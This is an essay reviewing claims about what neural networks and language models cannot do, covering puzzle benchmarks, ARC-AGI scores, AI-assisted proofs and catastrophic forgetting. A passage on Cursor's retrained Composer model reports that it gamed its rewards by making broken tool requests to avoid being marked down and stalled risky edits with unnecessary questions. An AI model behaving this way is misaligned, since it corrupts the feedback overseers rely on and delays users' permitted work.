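This reply is convincing for puzzles of moderate size, but the collapse was too sudden to come from a fixed chance of error on each move. Eight disks need about twice as many moves as seven, so a fixed chance of error would have lowered Claude's success rate from nearly 80% with seven disks to about 60% with eight, but it fell to almost zero. Claude may have stopped working through the moves carefully, or its errors may have become more likely as the list grew.

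Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. Gemini still failed at around eight disks, so the length of the answer alone did not explain the failure. Two copies of the model working together did worse. They began to struggle at four disks, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

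Results on River Crossing were very different when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which requires about 200 crossings. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem Apple found. Bubeck attributed the problem to a quirk in the training of earlier models. He gave no scores but said it would be interesting to revisit the results.

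### Carrying out, planning and programming

The two versions of River Crossing test different abilities. With a boat for four, an easy routine works. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Gemini only had to carry out this procedure, and did so for about 200 crossings. With five pairs and a boat for three, most moves lead to a forbidden combination or a dead end, so Gemini had to find a plan. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle takes.

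Tower of Hanoi mostly tests whether a model can carry out a procedure, since the method is well known and fixes every move. Failing at it is a weakness, but it doesn't show that a model can't find plans. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed with eight disks, yet it solved 161 of the 360 competition problems, including 28 in Blocksworld, where LAMA solved about as many. Language models can also write out a list of a few hundred moves. GPT-5's plan for the lifts had more actions than the 1,023 moves that ten disks require, although a lift problem usually allows many valid orders and Tower of Hanoi allows hardly any deviation.

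Having software manage the procedure can also make it reliable. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without long chains of thought. Their software gave it the current position and the rule for choosing the next move, asked for one move at a time and took a vote among several answers. Because the software kept track of the puzzle, the result doesn't show whether the model could have done so alone. But it does show that a system built on a transformer can carry out a very long procedure.

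*Writing a program* is easier still. Lawsen asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. They nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models may have memorized the program, which appears in many textbooks. Even so, the result shows that a model can write a correct procedure that it can't carry out step by step itself.

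Shojaee and colleagues did not allow tools because they wanted to study reasoning. That is a fair choice for an experiment, just as a mathematics teacher may ban software that does integrals. They also asked how a model that can't reliably follow steps by itself could be expected to write complex code. Later models can do so, as shown by METR's tests, which include programming tasks that take people days. The researcher Lawrence Chan, who has compared the Apple paper with earlier claims about the limits of neural networks, asked why anyone should judge the model alone when products such as ChatGPT can run programs.

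In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus called Apple's results "pretty devastating to LLMs" and said they confirmed the 1998 paper's argument that neural networks break down outside the range of their training data. Marcus admitted that many people also fail with eight disks, but said this is why people invented computers. Marcus argued that an artificial general intelligence should combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability, and would not trust global infrastructure to one that can't do arithmetic.

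Reliability matters as much as Marcus says, but a model doesn't have to do everything by hand to be reliable. People get reliable results by writing a program, and a language model with a code interpreter can do the same. Marcus objected that the code models write is not always reliable either. That criticism is stronger than the one about disks, but it concerns how often models make mistakes, not what their architecture prevents them from doing.

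## New kinds of problems and original results

Tower of Hanoi appears in so many textbooks that a model may already know the solution. AI researcher François Chollet designed a test on which this kind of prior knowledge should not help. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. Two people may play chess equally well even though one needed 100 games to reach that level and the other needed 10,000. Chollet's definition therefore accounts for what a system already knew, how much practice it had and how much the new task differs from the old ones.

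*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that intelligence is a process and skill is its output. It expresses doubt that efficient learning accounts for everything people mean by intelligence, but counts it as one sign of intelligence.

### A rule to find

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, a "before" and an "after", and the solver must work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. For example, every "before" grid might have green lines on a black background, and every "after" grid might show the same picture with the enclosed areas filled in yellow. If one loop in the new grid has a gap, the area inside it should stay black. Nobody tells the solver that the puzzle is about enclosure, and the next puzzle has a different rule. The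 puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects and counting. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the test, keeps some puzzles private so that developers can't train on them.

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% four years later, although a brute-force search through combinations of simple operations had reached up to 50% years before. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet explains the models' low scores by comparing a language model to a store of millions of small programs absorbed from human writing. The model uses the prompt to find and apply a program that fits, so it can gain any skill for which it has enough training data. But a new kind of puzzle requires a new program made from familiar pieces, and Chollet held that language models could not put one together while answering. On this view, a bigger model of the same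 kind would have more programs but would still be unable to combine them into new ones.

### Chollet on o3

In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on a private set of 100 puzzles, at about $26 per puzzle. A version that generated 1,024 answers per puzzle instead of six scored 87.5%, at $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle to do the same kind of task.

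Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and wrote that o3 "fixes the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm". He treated o3 as a different kind of system from earlier GPT models. He suggested that it searches through many chains of thought, each a program written in ordinary language, and that another model probably judges which ones are promising. He argued that no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to the same score, and concluded that "architecture is everything".

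Chollet admitted that he was speculating about how o3 worked. DeepSeek's R1, which came out a month later, shows that a model can learn to reason at length without a new network design, though it doesn't reveal how o3 works. Chollet had thought that models like o3 depended mainly on chains of thought labelled by human experts, but R1 did not. He was right that making GPT-4 bigger was not the solution, but wrong to treat the o3 result as proof that the architecture had to change.

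However, OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of ARC's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version that wasn't trained on them. Even at its most expensive setting, o3 failed about 9% of another set of puzzles, including some that people find easy.

### Harder puzzles and games without instructions

ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-2, has the same format, but its puzzles combine more rules and use symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. Chollet expected that o3 might score below 30% and that a smart person would score over 95%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the year's best entry scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in December 2026 and that Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25%. Another entry, a network with only 76 million parameters trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.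 That is far above GPT-4o's score on the easier test, although even GPT-3, an earlier model, was more than 2,000 times as large as this network.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. The player gets no rules or stated goal, and has to experiment to find out which shapes matter, what the actions do and what counts as winning.

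The score depends on how many actions a player needs, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats as a stand-in for the data, time and risk involved in learning. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who finished it. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than its median.

The table shows how scores changed. Scores in brackets are for runs in which OpenAI's own software kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next.

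| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Best competition entry | 91.25% | – |
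| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (99.9%) | $26,098 ($18,817) for the whole test |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% (100%) | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The July score puzzled OpenAI. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the same model had already proved the *cycle double cover conjecture*, an old problem in mathematics, yet it could hardly play games that ordinary people finish. The conjecture is that in any network that can't be split by cutting a single link, some collection of loops uses every link exactly twice. The test software caused much of the trouble with the games. When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and condensed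 long histories, the score tripled.

GPT-6 Astra then surpassed the human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI systems learned to finish the games. But people are still much cheaper. ARC Prize paid participants roughly $12.78 per game attempted, so the cost of Astra's best run would have paid for nearly 1,500 attempts.

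At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, Chollet argued that an artificial general intelligence shouldn't need special help with the games because ordinary people didn't, The Decoder reported. This is a good objection to software written for particular games, but a weaker one to software that preserves reasoning, since people also remember what they were thinking a move ago. In any case, Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with only the notes it chose to keep.

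These results refute the claim that language models can only apply programs they have already stored, at least for models that reason before they act. They go well beyond Gray's experiments, in which small transformers recovered one missing entry in a rule. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says Astra's success doesn't make it an artificial general intelligence.

Astra's notes included shorthand it invented, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a series of changes to two mechanisms. Marcus (2026), who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, calls this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. The shorthand does suggest that symbols help. But it isn't evidence that a network needs built-in symbolic machinery to produce them, since, as Marcus also complains, little is known about how Astra works.

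### Move 37

The designer of an ARC puzzle already knows the answer. A stronger claim is that language models can't discover anything that nobody knows. Jiqizhixin's *Ten Years On, LLMs Have Yet to Learn the Essence of the "Divine Move"* (2026) describes an autumn 2026 article in which Thore Graepel, one of the main researchers behind DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, came close to making this claim. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly through a move so odd that some observers suspected a bug. AlphaGo's neural network, which had learned from human games, estimated about a one in 10,000 chance that a professional would play it. A separate search procedure looked ahead and found that the move was good.

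Graepel argues that language models have intuition but not search, and that a chain of thought only produces more intuition because it comes from the same next-token prediction. Graepel adds that a model keeps no explicit, inspectable record of its beliefs, mixes its knowledge with its reasoning, and often makes up its explanations afterwards.

David Duvenaud, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto, replied that all this is true of people too. Graepel answered that people reason well only with pen and paper and a strict method. Duvenaud pointed out that language models could then presumably reason with similar tools. This reply seems right. Graepel's own proposal uses language models as components, so his argument is against using them alone. Graepel asked another critic whether language models had produced any powerful new scientific theory. The critic conceded that they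 had not yet, but blamed how developers train them, not their architecture.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics offers a clear test of originality, because a proof of an open conjecture can't have been in the training data. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, implies that a known formula closely estimates how many primes there are below any large number. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the formula is off by no more than about 1.1 million. For larger numbers, the maximum error is a smaller share of the total.

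Mathematicians had posed the Riemann hypothesis and spent more than 160 years developing related methods, and Alpöge guided the approach. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The model therefore did much of the decisive work, but the case doesn't show that Claude would have found the proof without a mathematician's guidance.

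The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. Nobody has to read all those lines or trust Claude, but people do have to check that the final statement really is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct a day after its release, following several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also used a computer to confirm the proof, a shorter version of 76,000 lines, and a proof of a more general hypothesis.

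Other results from that autumn differ in how much people contributed. In September, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They proved that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid's speed to infinity. But according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work. Until the dispute is settled, the result is better evidence that AI can carry out a difficult proof than that it can think of one.

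The fast algorithms for satisfiability are better evidence of original ideas. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm with no human input. The algorithm refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which most experts believed, so the model can't have been repeating their view.

These results refute the claim that language models cannot produce original results. The proofs probably combine known techniques in new ways, as most human proofs do. A critic could still object to this, but Chollet thought language models were unable to do it.

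### Answers a computer can check

A narrower position is that models succeed only where a computer can check the answer. Marcus expects Astra to do best in such fields and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. One reason to expect this is that training in these fields can use automatic rewards, which may also explain METR's results. A model working on a proof can also try thousands of approaches and keep the one that passes the check. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) add in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, which makes models look more capable than they are at ordinary work.

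Most of the evidence so far fits this position, but it concerns the feedback a model gets, not the design of its network. Automatic checking also doesn't remove the need for originality. Lean can check whether a step is valid, but not whether an unfinished approach will lead to a proof, so either Claude or Alpöge had to judge which ideas were worth pursuing.

### Einstein's lift

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of inference. Induction finds a rule in many examples, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and *abduction* invents an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy argues that language models are good at induction and increasingly at deduction, but that their architecture makes them "structurally incapable" of the abductive leap that produces a new scientific theory.

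The main example is Einstein's theory of general relativity. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. In a lift accelerating through empty space, dropped objects would hit the floor as if gravity were pulling them. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration were the same thing, and built the theory on that principle.

Einstein had very little data to suggest that a new theory of gravity was needed. Newton's laws were extremely accurate, and the one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system that only looks for rules to fit its data would have had almost no error to correct, and might well have added the planet too. Deduction would not have helped either, because it needs premises to start from. Zahavy thinks a language model could probably have derived general relativity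 from Einstein's assumptions, and might even have avoided a mistake that delayed him by two years. But Zahavy thinks Einstein found those assumptions by imagining physical sensations, which a model trained on language can't do. Zahavy proposes giving AI systems a world model in which they can carry out such thought experiments.

The Riemann proof doesn't refute this, because Zahavy limits the proposal to the physical sciences. But the argument rests on one historical case and largely on Einstein's own account of his thinking, which is weak evidence for what a network can't do. A model can also reason about a falling person or an accelerating lift from a description in words. Zahavy grants that ARC puzzles require part of the leap, since a few pairs of grids are too little data for ordinary induction, and AI systems can now solve those puzzles. In ARC-AGI-3 they also choose their own experiments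 and invent explanations for what happens. However, the rules of each game are already fixed, whereas Einstein was proposing new laws.

A direct test would be to train a model only on texts written before 1907 and see whether it arrived at Einstein's principle. Zahavy's claim still stands only because nobody has produced such a counterexample. ARC Prize plans to test for a similar ability with ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027. Faisal reports that the new test will focus on the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas, not just the application of known ones.

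### Reused ideas at Epoch AI

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on tasks from its own work that no program can check, including research planning and graphic design. Its staff grade the results by the standard they expect of one another. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met this standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center.

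In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This preference may help explain the other weaknesses, because a model that can't tell which of two drafts is better has little reason to replace the first. The preference also fits METR's experience with the tests that models designed.

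Epoch's findings are good evidence that today's models are less original in open-ended research than their work in mathematics suggests. But the findings come from one organisation's tasks, and the models' poor performance on them doesn't show that the architecture is responsible. The scores are also rising quickly. Hong and colleagues reported an average of 65% for Fable 5.1 in October, and its successor, Fable 5.2, averaged 82% a month later.

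## Learning new things without forgetting old ones

Epoch AI's scores rose between October and November because Anthropic had released a new model. Fable 5.1 did not get better at research by doing it, as a new employee would. Developers normally freeze a language model's weights before release, partly because a network trained on something new can abruptly lose what it learned before. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989 and called it *catastrophic interference*. Most researchers now call it *catastrophic forgetting*.

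### Why new learning disturbs old

Suppose a unit adds up two inputs, each with a weight of 0.5. Item A turns on both inputs and should produce 1, which it does. Item B turns on only the first input and should produce 0, but it produces 0.5. If training continues on B alone, gradient descent lowers the first weight to 0, which corrects the output for B. But A depends on that weight too, so its output falls to 0.5. Training doesn't correct this new error, because it only reduces the error on B.

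Weights of 0 and 1 would fit both items, and training that alternates between A and B would find them. This is therefore a learnability limit that depends on the order of the examples.

The same sharing of weights lets a network generalise. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, trained a network on facts about plants and animals, then added the fact that a sparrow is a bird. The network could then correctly output what sparrows can do, because it represented them much as it represented robins and canaries. Next they trained it on the fact that penguins can swim but not fly, without repeating the older facts. The network began to output that all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, can swim but not fly.

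### Sums and word lists

McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1 until it knew them all, then trained it on the 17 that include a 2. French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that the network's accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training and to 1% after five more. By the fifteenth round it got none of them right. At first it even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

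McCloskey and Cohen's second experiment copied a 1959 study in which people learned to answer nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", for example), then learned a second list that paired the same syllables with different adjectives. After mastering the second list, people could still recall more than half of the first. The network had an extra input that showed which list was being tested, but it lost practically all of the first list before it got anything right on the second. It learned both lists without trouble when it trained on them together. McCloskey and Cohen also tried more hidden units, different learning rates, extra practice on the first list and freezing some of the connections, but none of these helped enough.

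Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid forgetting in several other networks. These networks also did not steadily improve at telling studied items from new ones as they learned more, and sometimes got worse, whereas people generally improve.

French writes that McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff suggested that networks with one shared set of weights had a fundamental limitation, like the one Minsky and Papert had shown for perceptrons. Their evidence came from simulations rather than a theorem like Minsky and Papert's, and it showed only that particular networks forgot earlier items when trained on one set after another. Others disagreed almost at once, including Kortge, who in 1990 attributed the forgetting to the learning rule rather than the architecture and reduced it by changing how backpropagation assigned blame for errors.

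Living brains can also seem to lose old learning when they learn something new, much as neural networks do. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They took as long to make the second switch as the first, as if they had completely forgotten the original lesson. Rats that had learned both delays together could switch between them quickly.

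### Replay, protected weights and a second memory

The simplest remedy is *replay*, which mixes old examples with the new ones. When McClelland and colleagues taught the penguin facts this way, the network learned them more slowly, but this only slightly disturbed what it already knew. Replay requires the old data, but in 1995 Anthony Robins found a partial substitute. Before the new training starts, the researcher feeds random inputs to the network, records its outputs, and later mixes these pairs with the new examples. The pairs roughly record how the network behaved before the new training. A language model can do something similar by generating its own training text.

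*Elastic weight consolidation*, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, needs no old examples during the new training. Instead of reducing only the error on the new task, training reduces

L(w) + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here L(w) is the error on the new task, wᵢ is the current value of a weight, and wᵢ* is its value after the old task. Fᵢ estimates how sharply the network's answers on the old task change when that weight changes, and λ sets how much the old task matters overall. If one weight has an F of 100 and another has an F of 1, moving the first by 0.1 from its old value adds the same penalty as moving the second by 1. Training on the new task therefore mostly changes weights that the old task hardly uses.

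The method helps less when every weight matters to what the network has already learned. In the example with items A and B, both weights matter equally to A. The penalty would leave the second weight at 0.5 and stop the first somewhere between 0.5 and 0, so both answers would be wrong. The solution is to lower the first weight and raise the second, but the formula doesn't lead to it because it treats each weight separately.

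McClelland and colleagues proposed that the brain uses two memory systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, then replays them to the neocortex, which changes a little each time and so integrates them with older knowledge. This would explain why people with damage to the hippocampus often lose recent memories but keep old ones. In 1997 French, and separately Bernard Ans and Stéphane Rousset, built similar systems from two networks, one for new material and one for long-term storage. The networks exchanged the kind of artificial examples that Robins had used, and forgetting became gradual.

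Researchers can also reduce interference by making the representations of different items overlap less. But if a network's representations of robins and sparrows did not overlap at all, learning that robins fly would not help it learn that sparrows do.

### Starting with a lot of knowledge

The networks of 1989 started with random weights. McRae and Hetherington showed in 1993 that the forgetting disappeared if a network first trained on a random sample from a field with regular patterns, because later items resembled what it had already learned. In 2022, Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues at Google similarly found that large pretrained image networks forgot much less than ones trained from scratch, and that the advantage grew with the size of both the network and its original training set.

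The evidence on whether larger language models forget more is mixed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article, mentions signs that they may. The conflicting findings could both be right, since a model that starts with higher scores has more to lose.

Developers nevertheless train language models in stages, first on general text, then on conversations and then on problems with checkable answers, and the models can still write French and answer chemistry questions at the end. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) states that deep networks "almost completely lack" the ability to learn continually. That seems too strong for large pretrained models, although careless training on narrow data can damage them.

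### Fixed weights and good notes

Most products avoid the problem by not changing the model. When a chatbot remembers a user's job, the software has usually saved a note in a database and added it to a later prompt. *Retrieval* adds documents or web pages to the prompt in the same way. *DYNA* (2026) describes a system that stores new facts in a separate network of linked facts, so learning one cannot overwrite anything in the model. When a company wants to adjust the model itself, it can freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones, a method called *low-rank adaptation*. This works for modest changes but less well for teaching a very different skill.

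Safety is another reason, besides forgetting, to keep a model's weights fixed. If a model learned from every conversation, users could deliberately teach it to make racist remarks. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has pointed out that safety tests done before release might no longer apply if the model changed afterward.

Within a conversation, a model can learn a new format or rule from its prompt without changing its weights, and some models can take in about two million tokens at once. That would hold about two months of a job that produced 30,000 tokens of reading and writing a day, but agents use text much faster. Gemini 4 Carbon averages 123,000 tokens per task, so about 16 tasks would fill the space. An agent that works for months therefore has to summarise and discard text, and what it can learn depends on how well it chooses what to keep.

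### Is that learning on the job?

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. He compared using notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. He argued that no instructions would be good enough, because much of the skill comes from practice. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed that continual learning was a major gap.

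*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares today's models to people with amnesia who cannot form new memories, because a model loses whatever it learns in a conversation when the conversation ends. The comparison fits a model without notes, but a model with notes is in almost the opposite position. H.M., the best-known patient with this kind of amnesia, could not remember recent events, but people with similar damage can still improve at a skill such as tracing a figure in a mirror. A language model with notes can look up what happened yesterday but does not get more skilful through practice.

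Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that learning within a long context may be enough. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects larger systems with good context to become indistinguishable from people who learn on the job. *Prosaic Continual Learning* makes a similar case for combining long contexts with good summaries and detailed documentation.

Part of this dispute is over what "learning" means. If it means changing weights, a model with fixed weights cannot learn, but that does not determine how well the model will do a job. A more useful test is whether an agent improves as much over six months as a person in the same job. Notes should help most when the lessons are easy to write down, such as a client's preferences or the reason a program failed last time. Fable 5.2 relied on notes like these in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Patel's argument is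 more convincing for skills that people struggle to explain, such as judging which of two research ideas is more promising.

### Models that change after release

Google has proposed designs that change their weights during use. Titans, from December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a larger frozen model and updates the small network when the input is surprising. Nested Learning, from November 2025, gives a model some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly, rather like McClelland and colleagues' two memories. A model built this way, HOPE, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. But the versions tested had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests did not show whether HOPE could learn new skills in real work. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method was probably "just making the model forget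 a little bit less".

Older remedies already work in narrower settings. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual-learning methods on five years of maintenance data from Bosch. New product configurations entered production over time, 25 in all, and storing all the sensor data was impractical. The methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included ordinary further training and a separate model for each configuration. For language models, the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) reports promising results but says that integrating new knowledge smoothly remains a fundamental challenge.

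At least one widely used product, the programming tool Cursor, retrains its model on what users do. Cursor collects users' reactions to its coding model, Composer, such as whether they keep an edit or send an annoyed reply. It turns these into rewards, updates the weights, checks that the new version has not got worse at other tasks, and releases it. Daily Dose of DS, a data science newsletter, reports that in March 2026 this cycle could take as little as five hours. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's results, users kept 2.28% more of the edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor had earlier used the same approach for its autocomplete model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, the retrained autocomplete model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

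Composer's gains are small, and the model also learned bad habits. It made broken requests to its tools to avoid being marked down, and it put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the rewards. All users get the same updated model, so it does not learn one company's code as a new programmer would. Cursor said it was exploring how to tailor Composer to particular organisations.

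### Two verdicts

McCloskey and Cohen were right about the case they tested. A network trained only on new material can forget old material, and engineers still have to guard against this. But the broader suspicion that networks with shared weights cannot keep old knowledge while they learn turned out to be false. Replay, which mixes old material into the new training, prevented most of the forgetting without any change to the network. Replay arguably avoids the problem of learning things one after another rather than solving it, but people also keep returning to old material, and pretrained networks forget less even without replay.

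The present claim is that this limit will keep AI below human level until someone finds a new design. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution, and neither HOPE nor Composer is one. Liu's standard requires a system to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is solving, and absorb the result without overwriting what it knew. Nobody had demonstrated this by January 2026, and Composer falls short because Cursor's engineers choose the data and the rewards. So the claim still stands for work that takes months of practice, but only because there is no counterexample. Nobody has proved it, and models with fixed weights already finish tasks that take a person a week. Cursor can also retrain a language model several times a day, which makes it hard to call the limit architectural.

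## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table lists the main claims about what neural networks can't do. A proof and the conclusion critics drew from it have separate rows if they fared differently. LeCun and Chollet repeated two of the claims over several years, so those rows give no interval.

| Claim | Date | Basis | First strong counter-evidence | Years between | Verdict |
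|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perceptron can't compute parity unless some predicate covers every square | 1969 | Proof | None | – | Still standing |
| Extending perceptrons to many layers is "sterile" | 1969 | Intuition | Backpropagation, 1986 | 17 | Refuted |
| Networks can't explain why thought is systematic | 1988 | Principle | None that both sides accept | – | Undecided |
| Networks can't behave systematically | 1988 | Principle | GPT-3 on SCAN, 2022 | 34 | Refuted |
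| Some networks can't extend a rule like copying beyond their training space | 1998 | Proof | None | – | Still standing |
| Text alone can't teach a model what words mean | 2020 | Definition of meaning | None that both sides accept | – | Undecided |
| A model trained only on text can't do simple sums | 2020 | Observed failure | GPT-3, 2020 | Under 1 | Refuted |
| Text can't teach a model that an object moves with the table it is on | 2022 | Principle | GPT-3.5, 2022 | Under 1 | Refuted |
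| One transformer pass can do no more than a TC0 circuit | 2022 | Proof | None | – | Still standing |
| Language models therefore can't reason | 2022 onwards | The TC0 bound | Proof about chain of thought, 2023 | 1 | Refuted |
| No efficient method can learn human-like behaviour from data | 2024 | Proof about arbitrary behaviour | Guerzhoy's objection, 2024 | Under 1 | True as proved but not reaching the capability claimed |
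| Accumulating errors doom models that write one token at a time | By 2024 | Formula that assumes no repair | DeepSeek-R1 reworks its own steps, 2025 | Unclear | True as proved but not reaching the capability claimed |
| Language models must hallucinate | 2023 | Proof | Gemini 4 Argon nearly always declines when it can't answer, 2026 | 3 | True as proved but not reaching the capability claimed |
| Language models can't plan by themselves | 2024 | Observed failure and principle | DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | 1 | Refuted |
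| Reasoning models face a basic barrier on long puzzles | 2025 | Observed failure | GPT-5's plan of 1,729 actions, 2025 | Under 1 | Refuted for finding plans |
| Language models can only apply programs they have stored | By 2024 | Observed failure | o3 preview, 2024 | Unclear | Refuted |
| Language models can't discover anything new | 2026 | Principle | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | Under 1 | Refuted |
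| Language models can't invent a new physical theory | 2026 | Principle and one historical case | None | – | Still standing |
| Networks with shared weights can't keep old knowledge as they learn | 1989 | Observed failure | Forgetting disappears after broad early training, 1993 | 4 | Refuted |
| AI needs a new design to learn on the job | 2025 | Observed failure | None | – | Still standing |

### Where the arguments broke

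Six of these claims rest on a proof or a formula, and the mathematics holds in all six. The wider conclusions failed because they also relied on assumptions that were wrong. Minsky and Papert assumed that more layers would not help much, critics who cited the TC0 bound assumed that a model answers in one pass, and LeCun assumed that a model can't repair its errors. Marcus was more careful in 1998 and allowed that a different architecture might escape the limit.

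A correct proof can also stop applying when one of its assumptions is changed or refuted. Hahn's result on parity no longer applied once theorists put layer normalisation back into the model, and the argument against fast attention lost its main support when SETH was refuted.

The most common workaround was to let the system compute for longer, using extra layers for perceptrons and chain of thought for single-pass limits, planning and ARC puzzles. Different training data dealt with the reversal curse and much of the forgetting. Only two cases clearly needed a new kind of network. Hidden layers got around the limits of perceptrons, and transformers avoid most of the problem Marcus found. In both cases, the critics were right about the architecture they studied, but engineers stopped using it.

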